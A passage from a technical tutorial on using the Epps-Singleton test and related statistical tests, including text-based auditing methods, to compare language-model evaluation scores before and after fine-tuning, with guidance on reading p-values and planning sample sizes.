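SciPy applies the correction only if both samples have fewer than 25 scores, following Goerg and Kaiser's description of the rule. This makes the statistic jump at the cutoff. With 24 scores per model, a raw W of 11 shrinks to about 8.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.07. With 25 per model, W stays at 11 and the p-value is about 0.027. Any raw W between about 9.5 and 12.0 is significant at the 5% level with 25 scores per model but not with 24.

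The data do not change abruptly at the threshold. If the formula continued past it, C would be 0.796 at 25 scores per model and only 0.909 at 100. The p-values for sample sizes just above the threshold may therefore be too small.

The jump can be even larger when the samples differ in size. With 10 scores from one model and 24 from the other, C is 0.689. Adding one score to the larger sample turns the correction off and raises W by 45%, although the smaller sample still has only 10 scores. An evaluator with samples near this size can avoid the problem by using W in a permutation test, which needs neither the correction nor the chi-squared distribution.

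### Scores with only a few values

Many scores for language models take only a few values, such as pass/fail marks, ratings from 1 to 5, or the labels "refusal", "partial answer" and "full compliance" coded as 0, 1 and 2. For such scores, the cosines and sines drop out of the result.

If the scores take k different values, all answers with the same score map to the same point in four-dimensional space. Each model's average is then an average of k fixed points, weighted by the share of its answers at each value. *Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (2024) describes the calculation for discrete data this way, with means and covariances weighted by the counts.

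G therefore depends on the data only through the k differences between the two models' shares. Each model's shares add up to 1, so the differences add up to 0 and only k − 1 of them can vary freely. If k is at most 5, G's four dimensions are enough for each possible set of differences to produce a different G, so G contains the same information as the differences, expressed in other coordinates.

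Dividing by the full covariance matrix cancels the change of coordinates. Let d be the list of differences in shares, and let V be its estimated covariance matrix. Then

W = d′ V⁺ d,

with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a Wald chi-squared test of whether the two models have the same category frequencies. Neither t₁ nor t₂ appears in it.

With the default values of t, the result holds exactly for the raw W except in two cases. If two score values differ by an exact multiple of 15.7 times s, they map to the same point, and the test can't distinguish them. If the models have no score value in common, the estimated covariance is zero in the direction that separates them, so W is not usable. In the extreme case, where one model always passes and the other always fails, neither sample varies, so the estimated covariance is zero in every direction.

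For pass/fail scores, let p₁ and p₂ be the two pass rates. The formula becomes

W = (p₁ − p₂)² / (p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

This is the square of the usual z statistic for comparing two proportions, with each model's variance estimated separately ("unpooled"). In the earlier example, it is 0.01 / 0.00245 = 4.08. The Epps-Singleton test adds nothing here, and an evaluator would do better to report an ordinary comparison of two pass rates, which readers will recognise.

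For three categories, suppose 200 answers from the base model include 120 refusals, 40 partial answers and 40 full answers, and 200 from the fine-tuned model include 100, 40 and 60. W is 5.90 with two degrees of freedom, for a p-value of 0.052. Pearson's chi-squared test, the standard test for a table of counts, gives 5.82 and a p-value of 0.055. Coding the labels as 0, 1 and 10 instead of 0, 1 and 2 would not change W. The Epps-Singleton test ignores the order of the categories, so it cannot use the fact that a full answer is further from a refusal than a partial answer is.

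For ratings with more than five values, W doesn't reduce to a comparison of category frequencies in this way. On a scale from 1 to 7, the category shares can differ in six independent directions, but W covers only four, and t determines which four.

#### SciPy's rank warning

With k distinct scores, the covariance matrix has rank at most k − 1 for any t, so a pass/fail score always gives rank 1. When the rank is below four, SciPy warns that the matrix lacks full rank and adds, "This indicates a bad choice of the input t". That explanation is wrong when there are four or fewer distinct scores, because no choice of t can raise the rank to four. SciPy uses the rank it finds as the degrees of freedom, so the p-value remains valid as a large-sample approximation.

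If the scores have five or more distinct values, the evaluator should take the warning seriously, because it may mean that the chosen t maps different scores to the same points or that the two models' scores have few or no values in common.

SciPy returns W and the p-value but not the rank. An evaluator can check the rank by calculating the p-value for W from the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and comparing it with SciPy's. In the pass/fail example, using four degrees of freedom by mistake would give a p-value of 0.40 instead of 0.043. The R implementation stops with an error whenever the rank is below four, so it can't analyse pass/fail scores.

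### When most of the scores are equal

The test can't be computed for many of the rare events that safety evaluators look for. If more than three quarters of the pooled scores are identical, the 25th and 75th percentiles are equal, so s is zero and the second step divides by zero. This can happen even when the difference between the models is large. For example, if the base model fails on 2% of its answers and the fine-tuned model fails on 12% of an equal number, 93% of the pooled scores are passes.

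A smaller majority can also make s zero. On a scale from 1 to 5, this happens if 60% of the pooled scores are 3, with 20% below and 20% above.

SciPy's current code does not check for this. Dividing by zero makes t₁ and t₂ infinite, and the cosine of infinity is undefined, so every entry of the covariance matrix becomes NaN ("not a number"). With ordinary NumPy arrays, the pseudo-inverse routine then normally raises an error that a matrix decomposition did not converge, and the user gets no p-value. The older version 1.9.3 does not check for it either.

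SciPy does handle missing scores. If the judge fails to return a rating and the evaluator records it as NaN, the current version returns NaN for both W and the p-value by default, whereas version 1.9.3 stopped with an error. The current version also has an option to drop missing scores, but this can bias the comparison if the judge fails to rate one model's answers more often than the other's.

When the range is zero, supplying other values of t doesn't help because SciPy divides those by s as well. Adding a little random noise to the scores doesn't help either. It makes s tiny instead of zero, so t₁ and t₂ become huge. The less common scores then land almost anywhere on the circle, and the result depends on the noise.

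For pass/fail scores, the formula for two pass rates still works when s is zero because it doesn't contain s, but it is unreliable when failures are rare. Suppose the base model fails on none of 200 answers and the fine-tuned model fails on 6 of 200. The formula gives a statistic of 6.19 and a p-value of 0.013.

Fisher's exact test is a better choice here. It fixes the total at six failures and calculates how likely they are to all come from one model if the model labels are arbitrary. The probability is 0.015 for each model, so the two-sided p-value is 0.030. Like counting the 70 ways to split eight scores, this assumes the answers are independent. If both models answered the same prompts, McNemar's test is appropriate instead.

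For ratings, the evaluator can use a permutation test, but not with W as the statistic, because reshuffling the model labels leaves the pooled scores unchanged and s is still zero. The statistic could instead be the share of answers rated below the most common rating, or Pearson's chi-squared on the category counts. If there are several runs per prompt, the evaluator should again swap all of a prompt's scores between the models together.

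The evaluator can check whether s is zero before choosing the test. The check uses only the pooled scores, not which model produced each one, so the p-value of a permutation test remains valid as long as the evaluator named the substitute statistic in advance.

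## What the test detects and what it misses

The Epps-Singleton test can detect many kinds of difference between two sets of scores, so a test designed for one kind is usually more powerful when the scores differ in exactly that way. An evaluator choosing between tests needs to know which differences each can detect and how each handles tied scores.

### What the other tests compare

The t-test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error. Ties don't affect it. It uses the size of each change, so a few terrible answers can produce a significant result. It can't detect a change in spread that doesn't change the average.

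The Mann-Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. It pairs every base score with every fine-tuned score and counts how often the fine-tuned one is higher, with each tie counting as half. If neither model tends to score higher, the count should be near half of all pairs. If the base model has no scores of 80 or below, a fine-tuned score that drops from 85 to 0 changes the count by the same amount as one that drops from 85 to 80. Ties make the count less variable, and standard software adjusts for this.

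The Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramér-von Mises and Anderson-Darling tests all compare the models' cumulative shares, the share of each model's scores at or below a given value. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two models' shares. Cramér-von Mises squares the gap at every pooled score and adds up the squares. Anderson-Darling also adds up squared gaps but first divides each by H(1 − H), where H is the cumulative share of the pooled scores at that point. Because H(1 − H) is small near both ends of the scale, differences in the tails count for more.

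The usual p-values for these three tests assume continuous scores, which have no ties. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can still be used on discrete data, although Goerg and Kaiser conclude that it can't. According to RDocumentation's *KS2sample*, which describes a version of the test in R, ignoring ties gives an upper bound on the true p-value. The ordinary test is therefore conservative, meaning that it rejects less often than it should, but its rejections remain valid. The R version can also calculate the exact p-value by considering every way of dividing the pooled scores into two samples of the original sizes. SciPy's Anderson-Darling test adjusts for ties by default, but it only reports p-values between 0.1% and 25%, which can be a problem when a correction for multiple comparisons requires a smaller one.

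Pearson's chi-squared test compares the number of answers in each category and ignores the order of the categories. It can handle ties because it uses only these counts. But ratings from 0 to 100 leave most categories nearly empty, so the evaluator has to group them, and the result can depend on the grouping. The threshold for significance also rises with the number of categories. With 21 possible ratings (every multiple of 5), the chi-squared statistic must exceed 31.4 to be significant at the 5% level, whereas the Epps-Singleton statistic W, with four degrees of freedom, must exceed 9.5.

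*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) compares sets of 50 model outputs using two tests. It uses Mann-Whitney to check whether values in one set tend to be higher than in the other, and adds Kolmogorov-Smirnov to cover the shape of the distributions. It reports p-values from reshuffling alongside the standard ones.

### Equal means and medians, different scores

Suppose a judge gives each answer 0, 1 or 2. The base model gets 50 zeros, 100 ones and 50 twos. After fine-tuning, the counts are 80, 40 and 80. Both models have a mean and median of 1, but the fine-tuned model gets far fewer scores of 1.

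| Test | Statistic | Approximate p-value |
|---|---|---|
| t-test | t = 0 | 1 |
| Mann-Whitney | fine-tuned score higher in half of all pairs, counting ties as half | 1 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | D = 0.15 | 0.02, or 0.004 allowing for ties |
| Anderson-Darling | 7.4 | 0.005 |
| Cramér-von Mises | 1.5 | 0.0002 |
| Pearson's chi-squared | 39.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Epps-Singleton | W = 43.9 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The t-test and Mann-Whitney test miss the change completely because the extra zeros and extra twos cancel. The cumulative tests detect the change but understate it. The share of ones falls by 30 percentage points, from 50% to 20%, but the cumulative shares differ by at most 15 points. The cumulative share rises from 25% to 40% at a score of 0 and falls from 75% to 60% at a score of 1.

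With three categories, W depends only on the category shares, so the calculation is short. The shares of zeros and twos changed by the same amount, which reduces W to a comparison of the shares of ones:

W = 0.30² / (0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.2 × 0.8/200) = 0.09 / 0.00205 = 43.9.

With two degrees of freedom, the p-value is e^(−W/2), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Pearson's test does nearly as well, and more readers know it, so it is the better choice for a score with three values.

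The Anderson-Darling p-value of 0.005 comes from reshuffling the model labels. SciPy's default calculation would return 0.001, the lowest value it can report, because its critical values don't fit data with so many ties.

The Epps-Singleton test is less sensitive than the Mann-Whitney test or the t-test when scores move in one direction. In the previous section's example, the fine-tuned model gave fewer refusals and more full answers, and the Epps-Singleton statistic W had a p-value of 0.052. On the same counts, the p-value is about 0.021 for Mann-Whitney and about 0.017 for the t-test. Both of these tests use the order of the categories, which W ignores in this example.

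Something similar happens with continuous scores. Suppose both models' scores are normally distributed and differ only in their mean, and the samples are large enough to give the t-test 80% power. The Epps-Singleton test then has about 60% power. It captures almost all the same evidence, but with four degrees of freedom it needs a larger statistic to reject the null hypothesis. It would need about 50% more scores to reach 80% power.

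### Evidence on power

Epps and Singleton used simulations to compare their test with Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Anderson-Darling and Cramér-von Mises. According to Goerg and Kaiser's summary, Kolmogorov-Smirnov usually had less power than Epps-Singleton on continuous data, while the other two sometimes had more. For discrete data, the recommendation was to use Epps-Singleton. SciPy's documentation repeats this advice in more detail, recommending Epps-Singleton for discrete scores and for continuous samples of at least 25 each, and Anderson-Darling for smaller continuous samples.

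These findings depend on the distributions that Epps and Singleton simulated. They also chose the default values of t to work well in their simulations, so their results may overstate the test's power. *Gaining confidence on the correct realization of arbitrary quantum computations* offers some independent evidence. It compared Epps-Singleton with Kolmogorov-Smirnov on simulated outputs from quantum circuits, using 400 measurements per sample and 1,000 repetitions. Epps-Singleton was usually more powerful. The paper recommends simulating plausible differences and picking whichever test detects them more often. It also found that converting the outputs to numbers differently could increase the power of both tests, so the choice of score can matter as much as the choice of test.

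An evaluator can follow the same advice before fine-tuning a model. Starting with a set of scores from the base model, they could lower a few scores to near zero, shift every score by two points, or move middling scores to the extremes, then count how often each test rejects the null hypothesis.

Single datasets are weaker evidence. On the salivation data, the Epps-Singleton and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests disagree less than Goerg and Kaiser's comparison suggests. Goerg and Kaiser contrast an Epps-Singleton p-value of 0.0044 with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value of 0.055, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov output also gives an exact p-value of 0.035, which is more appropriate for samples of ten.

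Their other example, in which people in Germany and China chose how much of a stake of 10 to send to a partner, shows more clearly what an omnibus test adds. Of the 20 participants in each country, five in China and two in Germany sent 0 or 1, while nine in China and four in Germany sent 7 or more. These differences have opposite effects on the rank sum, which explains the high Mann-Whitney p-value of 0.389. A t-test gives a p-value of about 0.39. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a D of 0.25 and a p-value between 0.19 and 0.57, depending on how much the ties affect it.

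The Epps-Singleton p-value of 0.064 depends heavily on the small-sample correction, which reduces W from 11.7 to 8.90. Without it, the p-value would be about 0.02.

### The periodic blind spot

The Epps-Singleton test can miss a change that an ordinary t-test finds easily. The cause is the step that wraps scores around a circle.

The cosine and sine of 0.4x/s repeat whenever the score x increases by 2πs/0.4, or about 15.7s, where s is the semi-interquartile range. The cosine and sine of 0.8x/s complete exactly two cycles over the same distance, so all four values repeat together.

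Suppose a base model's ratings centre on 85 with a standard deviation of 6. The interquartile range is then about 8, so s is about 4 and the pattern repeats every 63 points. Fine-tuning leaves 97% of the answers unchanged but moves the other 3% from around 85 to around 22. That is one period lower, so the moved answers land almost where they started on the circle. With 1,000 independent scores per model, the test rejects only about 5% of the time, the same rate as if fine-tuning had changed nothing.

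The t-test usually detects this change. Moving 3% of the answers by 63 points lowers the average by 1.89. It also raises the fine-tuned model's variance from 36 to about 151, so the standard error of the difference is √((36 + 151)/1000), or about 0.43. Dividing 1.89 by 0.43 gives a t of about 4.4 and a p-value near 0.00001.

Tests that ignore how far the answers moved do badly here. The 30 moved answers create a gap of only 3 percentage points between the cumulative shares, and chance alone often produces a Kolmogorov-Smirnov D that large in samples of 1,000. The Mann-Whitney test would usually miss the change too, because its expected result is about 1.2 standard errors from zero.

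This blind spot appears only when the answers shift by close to a whole number of periods. If the same answers had moved to about 54, half a period lower, they would lie on the opposite side of the circle for 0.4x/s, and W would usually detect the change. On a scale from 0 to 100, a full period fits only if s is below about 6.4, which corresponds to an interquartile range below about 12.7. Safety evaluations may well produce such scores, because a well-behaved model often gets similar high ratings on most prompts. The narrower its range of ratings, the more points on the scale fall at the same place on the circle as its normal score. With an interquartile range of 4, answers rated near 54 and near 22 would both fall at the same place as answers rated 85.

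### Ways around it

One remedy is to add a smaller value of t. SciPy accepts a list of any length, so the evaluator could use 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. All three are multiples of 0.2, so the pattern repeats only every 31.4s, which is about 126 points in the example and longer than the whole scale. At t = 0.2, a drop of 63 points moves an answer halfway round the circle. W would average around 35, well above the 12.6 required for significance with six degrees of freedom. The test would lose some power against changes that the default version already detects, because the default has four degrees of freedom and requires a W of only 9.5.

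A larger value, such as 1.0, would help much less. It also separates 85 from 22, but it already spreads the ordinary scores around most of the circle, so 3% of the answers hardly move the average.

As with judge prompts, the evaluator has to fix the values of t in advance.

Another option is to add a t-test, which can detect the kind of difference that the Epps-Singleton test misses here but would miss the one in the three-category example above. Running both tests requires a correction for multiple comparisons.

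The most direct remedy is to count bad answers. If the evaluator decides in advance that any rating below 50 is bad, the base model in the example has essentially no bad answers and the fine-tuned model has about 30 in 1,000. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ for counts of 0 and 30, far smaller than the t-test's. The result is also easier to interpret, because it estimates how often the fine-tuned model gives a bad answer. An evaluator who is mainly worried about bad answers should use this as the main test. It can't detect changes that stay on one side of the cut-off, so W is still useful for finding changes the evaluator did not anticipate.

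### Why more data doesn't always help

Statisticians call a test consistent if its power approaches 100% as the samples grow, whatever the difference between the distributions. The periodic blind spot means that the Epps-Singleton test is not consistent.

Chwialkowski, Ramdas, Sejdinovic and Gretton show in *Fast Two-Sample Testing with Analytic Representations of Probability Measures* that the problem can also occur with scores that aren't periodic. Two different distributions can have characteristic functions that agree over a whole interval of t, and the test can't distinguish them if every tested value lies in that interval.

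Their proof uses triangular functions that equal 1 − w|t| when |t| is below 1/w, and zero everywhere else. Each value of w gives the characteristic function of a different distribution. Once t is large enough, all the functions with sufficiently large w are zero and therefore equal. Drawing t at random doesn't solve the problem, because for any chosen set of random draws, there are infinitely many distributions that the test will fail to separate with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The Epps-Singleton test avoids the problem for the triangular family, whose members differ only in scale, because it divides t by s. This rescaling doesn't remove the periodic blind spot.

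Chwialkowski and his co-authors propose two alternatives. One multiplies each cosine and sine by a weight that shrinks with distance from a chosen point. Answers rated 22 and 85 then count differently, even if they have the same position on the circle. The weighting also makes the characteristic functions smooth enough that two different ones can agree only at isolated values of t, which a random draw will almost certainly avoid. This guarantee covers only distributions with a bounded density, which whole-number ratings don't have.

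The other alternative works for all distributions. It replaces the cosines and sines with bell-shaped curves centred on randomly chosen scores. For each curve, it compares the average height at one model's scores with the average height at the other's. A curve centred on a low rating is high only near that rating, so averaging its heights is similar to counting bad answers without a sharp cutoff.

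Both tests are still fast, since their running time grows in proportion to the number of scores. But consistency only means that a test's power approaches 1 as the number of scores grows. *Efficient Nonparametric Smoothness Estimation* points out that the power of the weighted test can rise arbitrarily slowly if the random values of t are unlucky. With a few hundred answers, a well-chosen count or a suitable set of t values may matter more than consistency.

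### Comparing the text itself

If fine-tuning makes the model flatter its users but the judge rates helpfulness, the ratings may hardly change, and none of these tests will detect much. Several recent tests compare the text of the answers instead, which avoids the need to choose a score.

#### Matching words position by position

The test by Gao and colleagues uses a string kernel, a function that measures how similar two pieces of text are. Their kernel counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test compares the similarity within each model's answers with the similarity between the two models' answers. If the models are the same, these should be about equal. If the gap is larger than it usually is after randomly reshuffling the answers between the models, that is evidence that the models differ.

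Gao and colleagues tried this on five models, using 25 prompts that asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages. The altered versions either stored the model's weights at lower precision or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 per model, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Its power was much lower for the mildest loss of precision.

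The main advantage over a test on one score is that this test can find changes nobody thought to measure. It also needs no judge, so judge errors can't distort the result. The test is cheap too. Gao and colleagues checked 31 commercial versions of Llama models for less than a dollar each and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

The main limitation is that a rejection is only weak evidence of a difference in quality. On a set of programming problems, the measured distance between two versions of a model explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. In one comparison, both versions almost always failed, but one wrote incorrect code while the other produced gibberish. The text test correctly detected a large difference that a pass/fail score would have missed. The reverse problem is more common after fine-tuning, when a harmless change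 of style can be enough to cause a rejection.

The test compares the mix of tokens at each position separately, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose one model answers "Yes, safe" half the time and "No, unsafe" the other half, while another model answers "Yes, unsafe" and "No, safe" equally often. Each word is equally common at its position in both models, so the kernel can't separate them, even though they never give the same answer.

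#### Ranking each answer among the base model's answers

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, take one answer to each prompt from the model under test and many from a reference model. For a comparison with the base model, the steps are:

1. For each of 100 prompts, collect one answer from the fine-tuned model and 100 from the base model.
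2. Give every answer a number based on how likely the base model considers its tokens. At each position, find where the token comes in the base model's list of candidates, take the logarithm of that rank, and average over the answer.
3. Find what share of the base model's 100 numbers are lower than the fine-tuned model's number, breaking ties at random.
4. Use a Cramér-von Mises test to check whether the 100 shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the models are identical.

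The rank test reduces each answer to a single number and compares it only with the numbers for other answers to the same prompt, so differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out, as in a paired test. Zhu and colleagues showed how much this matters by also running a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the same numbers pooled across all prompts. They mixed answers from a lower-precision version of Gemma-2-9B with answers from the original in varying proportions, then averaged each test's power over those proportions. The average power was 0.39 for the rank test, 0.21 for the string kernel test and 0.02 for the pooled Kolmogorov-Smirnov test.

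The rank test also had the highest power on Llama and Mistral models fine-tuned on 500 examples of either harmless or harmful instructions, and it detected changes within the first pass through the data. These comparisons gave each test the same number of answers from the model under test, but the rank test used 10,000 reference answers in each trial and the string kernel used 100. That comparison suits someone who pays an outside company for each answer and can run the reference model cheaply. It is weaker evidence of an advantage for an evaluator who runs both models. The rank test also requires the base model's token probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models.

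Ranks have another advantage over the string kernel, which can fail to match similar answers when their characters are shifted. One company's version of Mistral left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every later character by one position. The string-kernel test rejected every time, but only 21% of the time after Zhu and colleagues restored the space. The rank test rejected 19% of the time with the space still missing.

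An evaluator could apply the same idea to a judge's ratings by ranking the rating of each fine-tuned model's answer among the base model's ratings for the same prompt. This would detect the difference in the earlier case, where the two models succeed on opposite halves of the prompts and W is zero. The fine-tuned model's ranks would all be 0 or 1 instead of spread evenly.

#### Comparing meaning

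Both tests above can respond to a change in wording that doesn't change the meaning. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar address this in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* by using an embedding model, which turns answers with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. For a single prompt, they measure the similarity between pairs of base answers, and between base answers and answers from the altered system. The size of the difference between these two sets of similarities is their effect size, and they calculate a p-value by reshuffling the answers.

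In one experiment, models answered a medical question with an added instruction to play a role. None of the four medical roles changed GPT-4's answers significantly, but two of the four other roles, comedian and AI conference reviewer, did. Smaller models did not show this pattern. Some gave significantly different answers when told to act as a doctor or nurse but not as a comedian.

This focus on meaning makes the test less sensitive to other differences. When Rauba and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4, only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly. Gao and colleagues' test detected every substitution of one model for another, except within the Llama family. There, its power was about 75% for the pairs they report. The experiments used different prompts and sample sizes, so their results can't be used to rank the two methods. But models from different companies rarely have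 identical outputs, so a nonsignificant result in the comparison with GPT-4 is weak evidence that the models answer alike.

The result also depends on the embedding model, much as a test on ratings depends on the judge. An embedding model may place "take this with food" close to "do not take this with food", although the difference could matter to a patient. A judge with specific instructions can check for that error. The test also handles one prompt at a time, so an evaluator with 200 prompts would get 200 p-values and need to correct them for multiple comparisons. A test on one score can give a single p-value for the whole set.

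## Reading the statistic and the p-value

If two models' scores come from the same distribution and the samples are large, the Epps-Singleton statistic W averages about the same as its degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom, a W of 4 is therefore unremarkable. An evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when W exceeds a critical value, which depends on the degrees of freedom and on the error level, the share of false rejections the evaluator will accept:

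| Degrees of freedom | 10% level | 5% level | 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.71 | 3.84 | 6.63 |
| 2 | 4.61 | 5.99 | 9.21 |
| 3 | 6.25 | 7.81 | 11.34 |
| 4 | 7.78 | 9.49 | 13.28 |

Ratings with five or more distinct values normally give four degrees of freedom, and the p-value then has a simple formula:

p = e^(−W/2) (1 + W/2).

For the salivation data, W is 15.14 and W/2 is 7.57, so the p-value is e^(−7.57) × (1 + 7.57) = 0.000516 × 8.57 = 0.0044, as Goerg and Kaiser report. In their other example, W is 8.90 and the p-value is 0.064. W is hard to interpret without its degrees of freedom, since a W of 9 has a p-value of 0.061 with four degrees of freedom but 0.0027 with one.

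### A p-value of 0.000

*Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* reports p-values of 0.000 for W values of 93.975 and 52.584. The formula never gives exactly zero, so 0.000 is a rounded value that means only "below 0.0005". With four degrees of freedom, any W above 20 would round to 0.000. The unrounded p-values are about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the first W and 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the second.

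Very small p-values from the Epps-Singleton test are not accurate, because they come from a chi-squared approximation that can be badly wrong far into the tail. The example in SciPy's documentation, with 100 scores per sample, has a W of 316.6 and a p-value of 2.8 × 10⁻⁶⁷, which is too far into the tail to be trusted as an exact number. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) recommend giving the actual p-value unless it is very small, for example under 0.001, in which case an inequality is enough. An evaluator can report "p < 0.001" with W and its degrees of freedom, and a reader who needs the p-value to calculate adjusted p-values can work it out from those.

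### The chance of being wrong

Goerg and Kaiser write that the p-value "gives the probability of falsely rejecting" the null hypothesis, which is a common mistake. The p-value is a probability calculated on the assumption that the null hypothesis is true. A rejection is false only when the null hypothesis is true, so how often rejections are wrong depends on how often the null hypothesis is true, which the p-value doesn't measure.

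For example, suppose an auditor checks 100 hosted copies of a published model, 90 of which are unaltered. At the 5% level, the auditor should expect to reject 4.5 of the unaltered copies. If the test has 80% power against the alterations, the auditor should also expect to reject 8 of the 10 altered copies. About 36% of the rejections would then be wrong, although each has a p-value below 0.05.

*Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how people interpret these statistics, with more than 15,000 participants. One study gave people six false statements about a significant result, including that they now knew the probability that rejecting the null hypothesis was the wrong decision. Eighty percent of the methodology instructors, about 90% of the research psychologists and all of the psychology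 students believed at least one of the statements. Some of the researchers who wrote such surveys were also confused. In one survey, the answer key defined a p-value as the "probability to reject the null hypothesis when it's true", which is the error level.

A small p-value can also result from a broken assumption. Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption used to calculate it, including that the scores are independent and that nobody chose the analysis for its result. An evaluator who sees a tiny p-value should therefore check for correlated runs before concluding anything about the fine-tuning.

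### Which level, and who chose it

A significance level limits false rejections only if the evaluator fixes it in advance. Goerg and Kaiser call the difference between their German and Chinese participants significant at p = 0.0636, which assumes a 10% level they don't state. Their program prints the critical values for 10%, 5% and 1% together, which makes it easy to choose a level after seeing W. They also write that the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects "at a level of 5.5%" on the salivation data, but 5.5% is the p-value.

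Statisticians disagree about whether to use fixed levels at all. In the American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, Wasserstein and Lazar advised against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, and noted that a p-value near 0.05 is weak evidence by itself. Matthews (2026) describes what followed. In 2019, Wasserstein and two co-authors called for researchers to stop using thresholds and the term "statistical significance". Others had proposed lowering the threshold to 0.005, estimating that new findings would then be about twice as likely to replicate. Critics replied that 0.005 was just as arbitrary and that researchers would need larger studies or would miss more real effects.

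The American Statistical Association's *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* (2021) defends p-values and significance tests when researchers apply them properly. It accepts thresholds when a decision is needed, if they reflect the study's goals and the consequences of a mistake. Mayo (2026) goes further in *Comments on "The ASA p-value statement 10 years on"*, arguing that a test needs some threshold because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

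The task force's advice suits model evaluation, since evaluators usually have to make a decision. A 10% level may be sensible if a rejection only means that someone will read 50 more outputs, but the level should be lower if a rejection will delay a release or support a published claim. At the 0.5% level, W must exceed 14.86 with four degrees of freedom, and keeping 80% power takes about 57% more scores than at the 5% level.

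### W grows with the sample

In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, each model had 200 scores and W was 43.9. If each model had 400 scores in the same proportions, W would be 87.8 and the p-value would fall from 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 9 × 10⁻²⁰. The difference between the models would be the same. W divides the squared difference by its sampling variance, and doubling both samples halves that variance. (The small-sample correction complicates this below 25 scores per model.)

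W can't be used to compare the sizes of changes across studies with different numbers of outputs. Even with equal samples, a larger W can come from a smaller change in a less variable score. Dividing W by the number of scores per model removes most of the dependence on sample size, but the result is still in units that few readers can picture.

P-values are also unreliable for ranking fine-tuned models by how much they changed. Suppose each model gives 200 answers, of which 60% pass for the base model, 50% for one fine-tuned model and 51% for another. Comparing each fine-tuned model with the base model gives p-values of 0.043 and 0.069, so only the first result is significant at the 5% level, although the fine-tuned models' pass rates differ by one percentage point. To find out which changed more, an evaluator has to compare the two fine-tuned models directly.

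### Exact equality is rarely plausible

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and therefore the probabilities of at least some tokens, so the distribution of scores is unlikely to stay exactly the same. Except in cases such as a score on which both models always pass, the null hypothesis is probably false for most scores before anyone collects data. The remaining question is whether the sample is large enough to detect the difference.

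Suppose fine-tuning lowers a pass rate from 60% to 59%. With 200 answers per model, the test rejects about 5.5% of the time, barely more often than if nothing had changed. With 38,000 answers per model it rejects about 80% of the time, and with 100,000 more than 99%. A large automated evaluation can collect that many answers, so a significant result may reflect the sample size more than the size of the change in the model.

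Assuming a claim in order to refute it is ordinary logic, as in a proof by contradiction, and Mayo is right that a small p-value is the statistical version. Mayo makes this point in reply to Matthews, who argues that because a p-value assumes that the result is a fluke, it can't be used to decide whether that assumption is valid. Even a valid rejection, though, is only informative if someone might have believed the null hypothesis. Someone might believe that a hosted model is identical to the published one. People usually wouldn't believe that fine-tuning left the distribution of a model's scores exactly unchanged, so in that case it is more useful to estimate the size of the change or test whether it exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance.

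### When the test does not reject

A p-value above 0.05 means that a W this large would not be unusual if the distributions were the same, but it might not be unusual if they were different either. With 50 answers per model and pass rates of 60% and 50%, the p-value is 0.31, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a drop of 29 points to a rise of 9, so fine-tuning could have lowered the pass rate substantially. With 5,000 answers per model and pass rates of 60% and 59.5%, the p-value is 0.61, and the interval runs from a drop of 2.4 points to a rise of 1.4. Neither result is significant, but only the second is good evidence that any change in the pass rate is small.

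The way a paper presents a nonsignificant result affects how people read it. In one study that Lytsy and colleagues reviewed, 39% of students took such a result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

Several nonsignificant results can also be significant when combined. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies, each with a p-value of 0.10. Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values, combines them into an overall p-value of 0.01. An evaluator who gets 0.10 on each of five independent sets of prompts shouldn't report that there was no evidence of a difference.

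A narrow interval for the pass rate or the average does not rule out other changes, including those the test misses because of its periodic blind spot.

### Planning the number of outputs

The evaluator can work out beforehand how many scores the test needs. When the distributions differ, W is larger on average than its degrees of freedom, and the extra amount is called the noncentrality. For 80% power at the 5% level, it has to be about 7.85 with one degree of freedom, 9.63 with two, or 11.94 with four. It grows in proportion to the sample size, so the number of scores needed per model is

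n = required noncentrality / effect per score,

where the effect per score is the amount that each additional score per model adds to W.

In the example with scores of 0, 1 and 2, W was 43.9 with 200 scores per model, or 0.22 per score. If those proportions are the true ones, the evaluator needs 9.63 / 0.22, or about 44 scores per model. An evaluator who had predicted that scores of 1 would become rarer could have tested just the share of 1s, with one degree of freedom, and would have needed about 36 scores per model. An effect of the same size with four degrees of freedom would require about 54.

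In the example with refusals, partial answers and full answers, W was 5.90 with 200 scores per model, or about 0.03 per score. Detecting this change with 80% power takes about 326 scores per model, and 200 give only about 58% power. The p-value of 0.052 is therefore unsurprising, because the study was too small.

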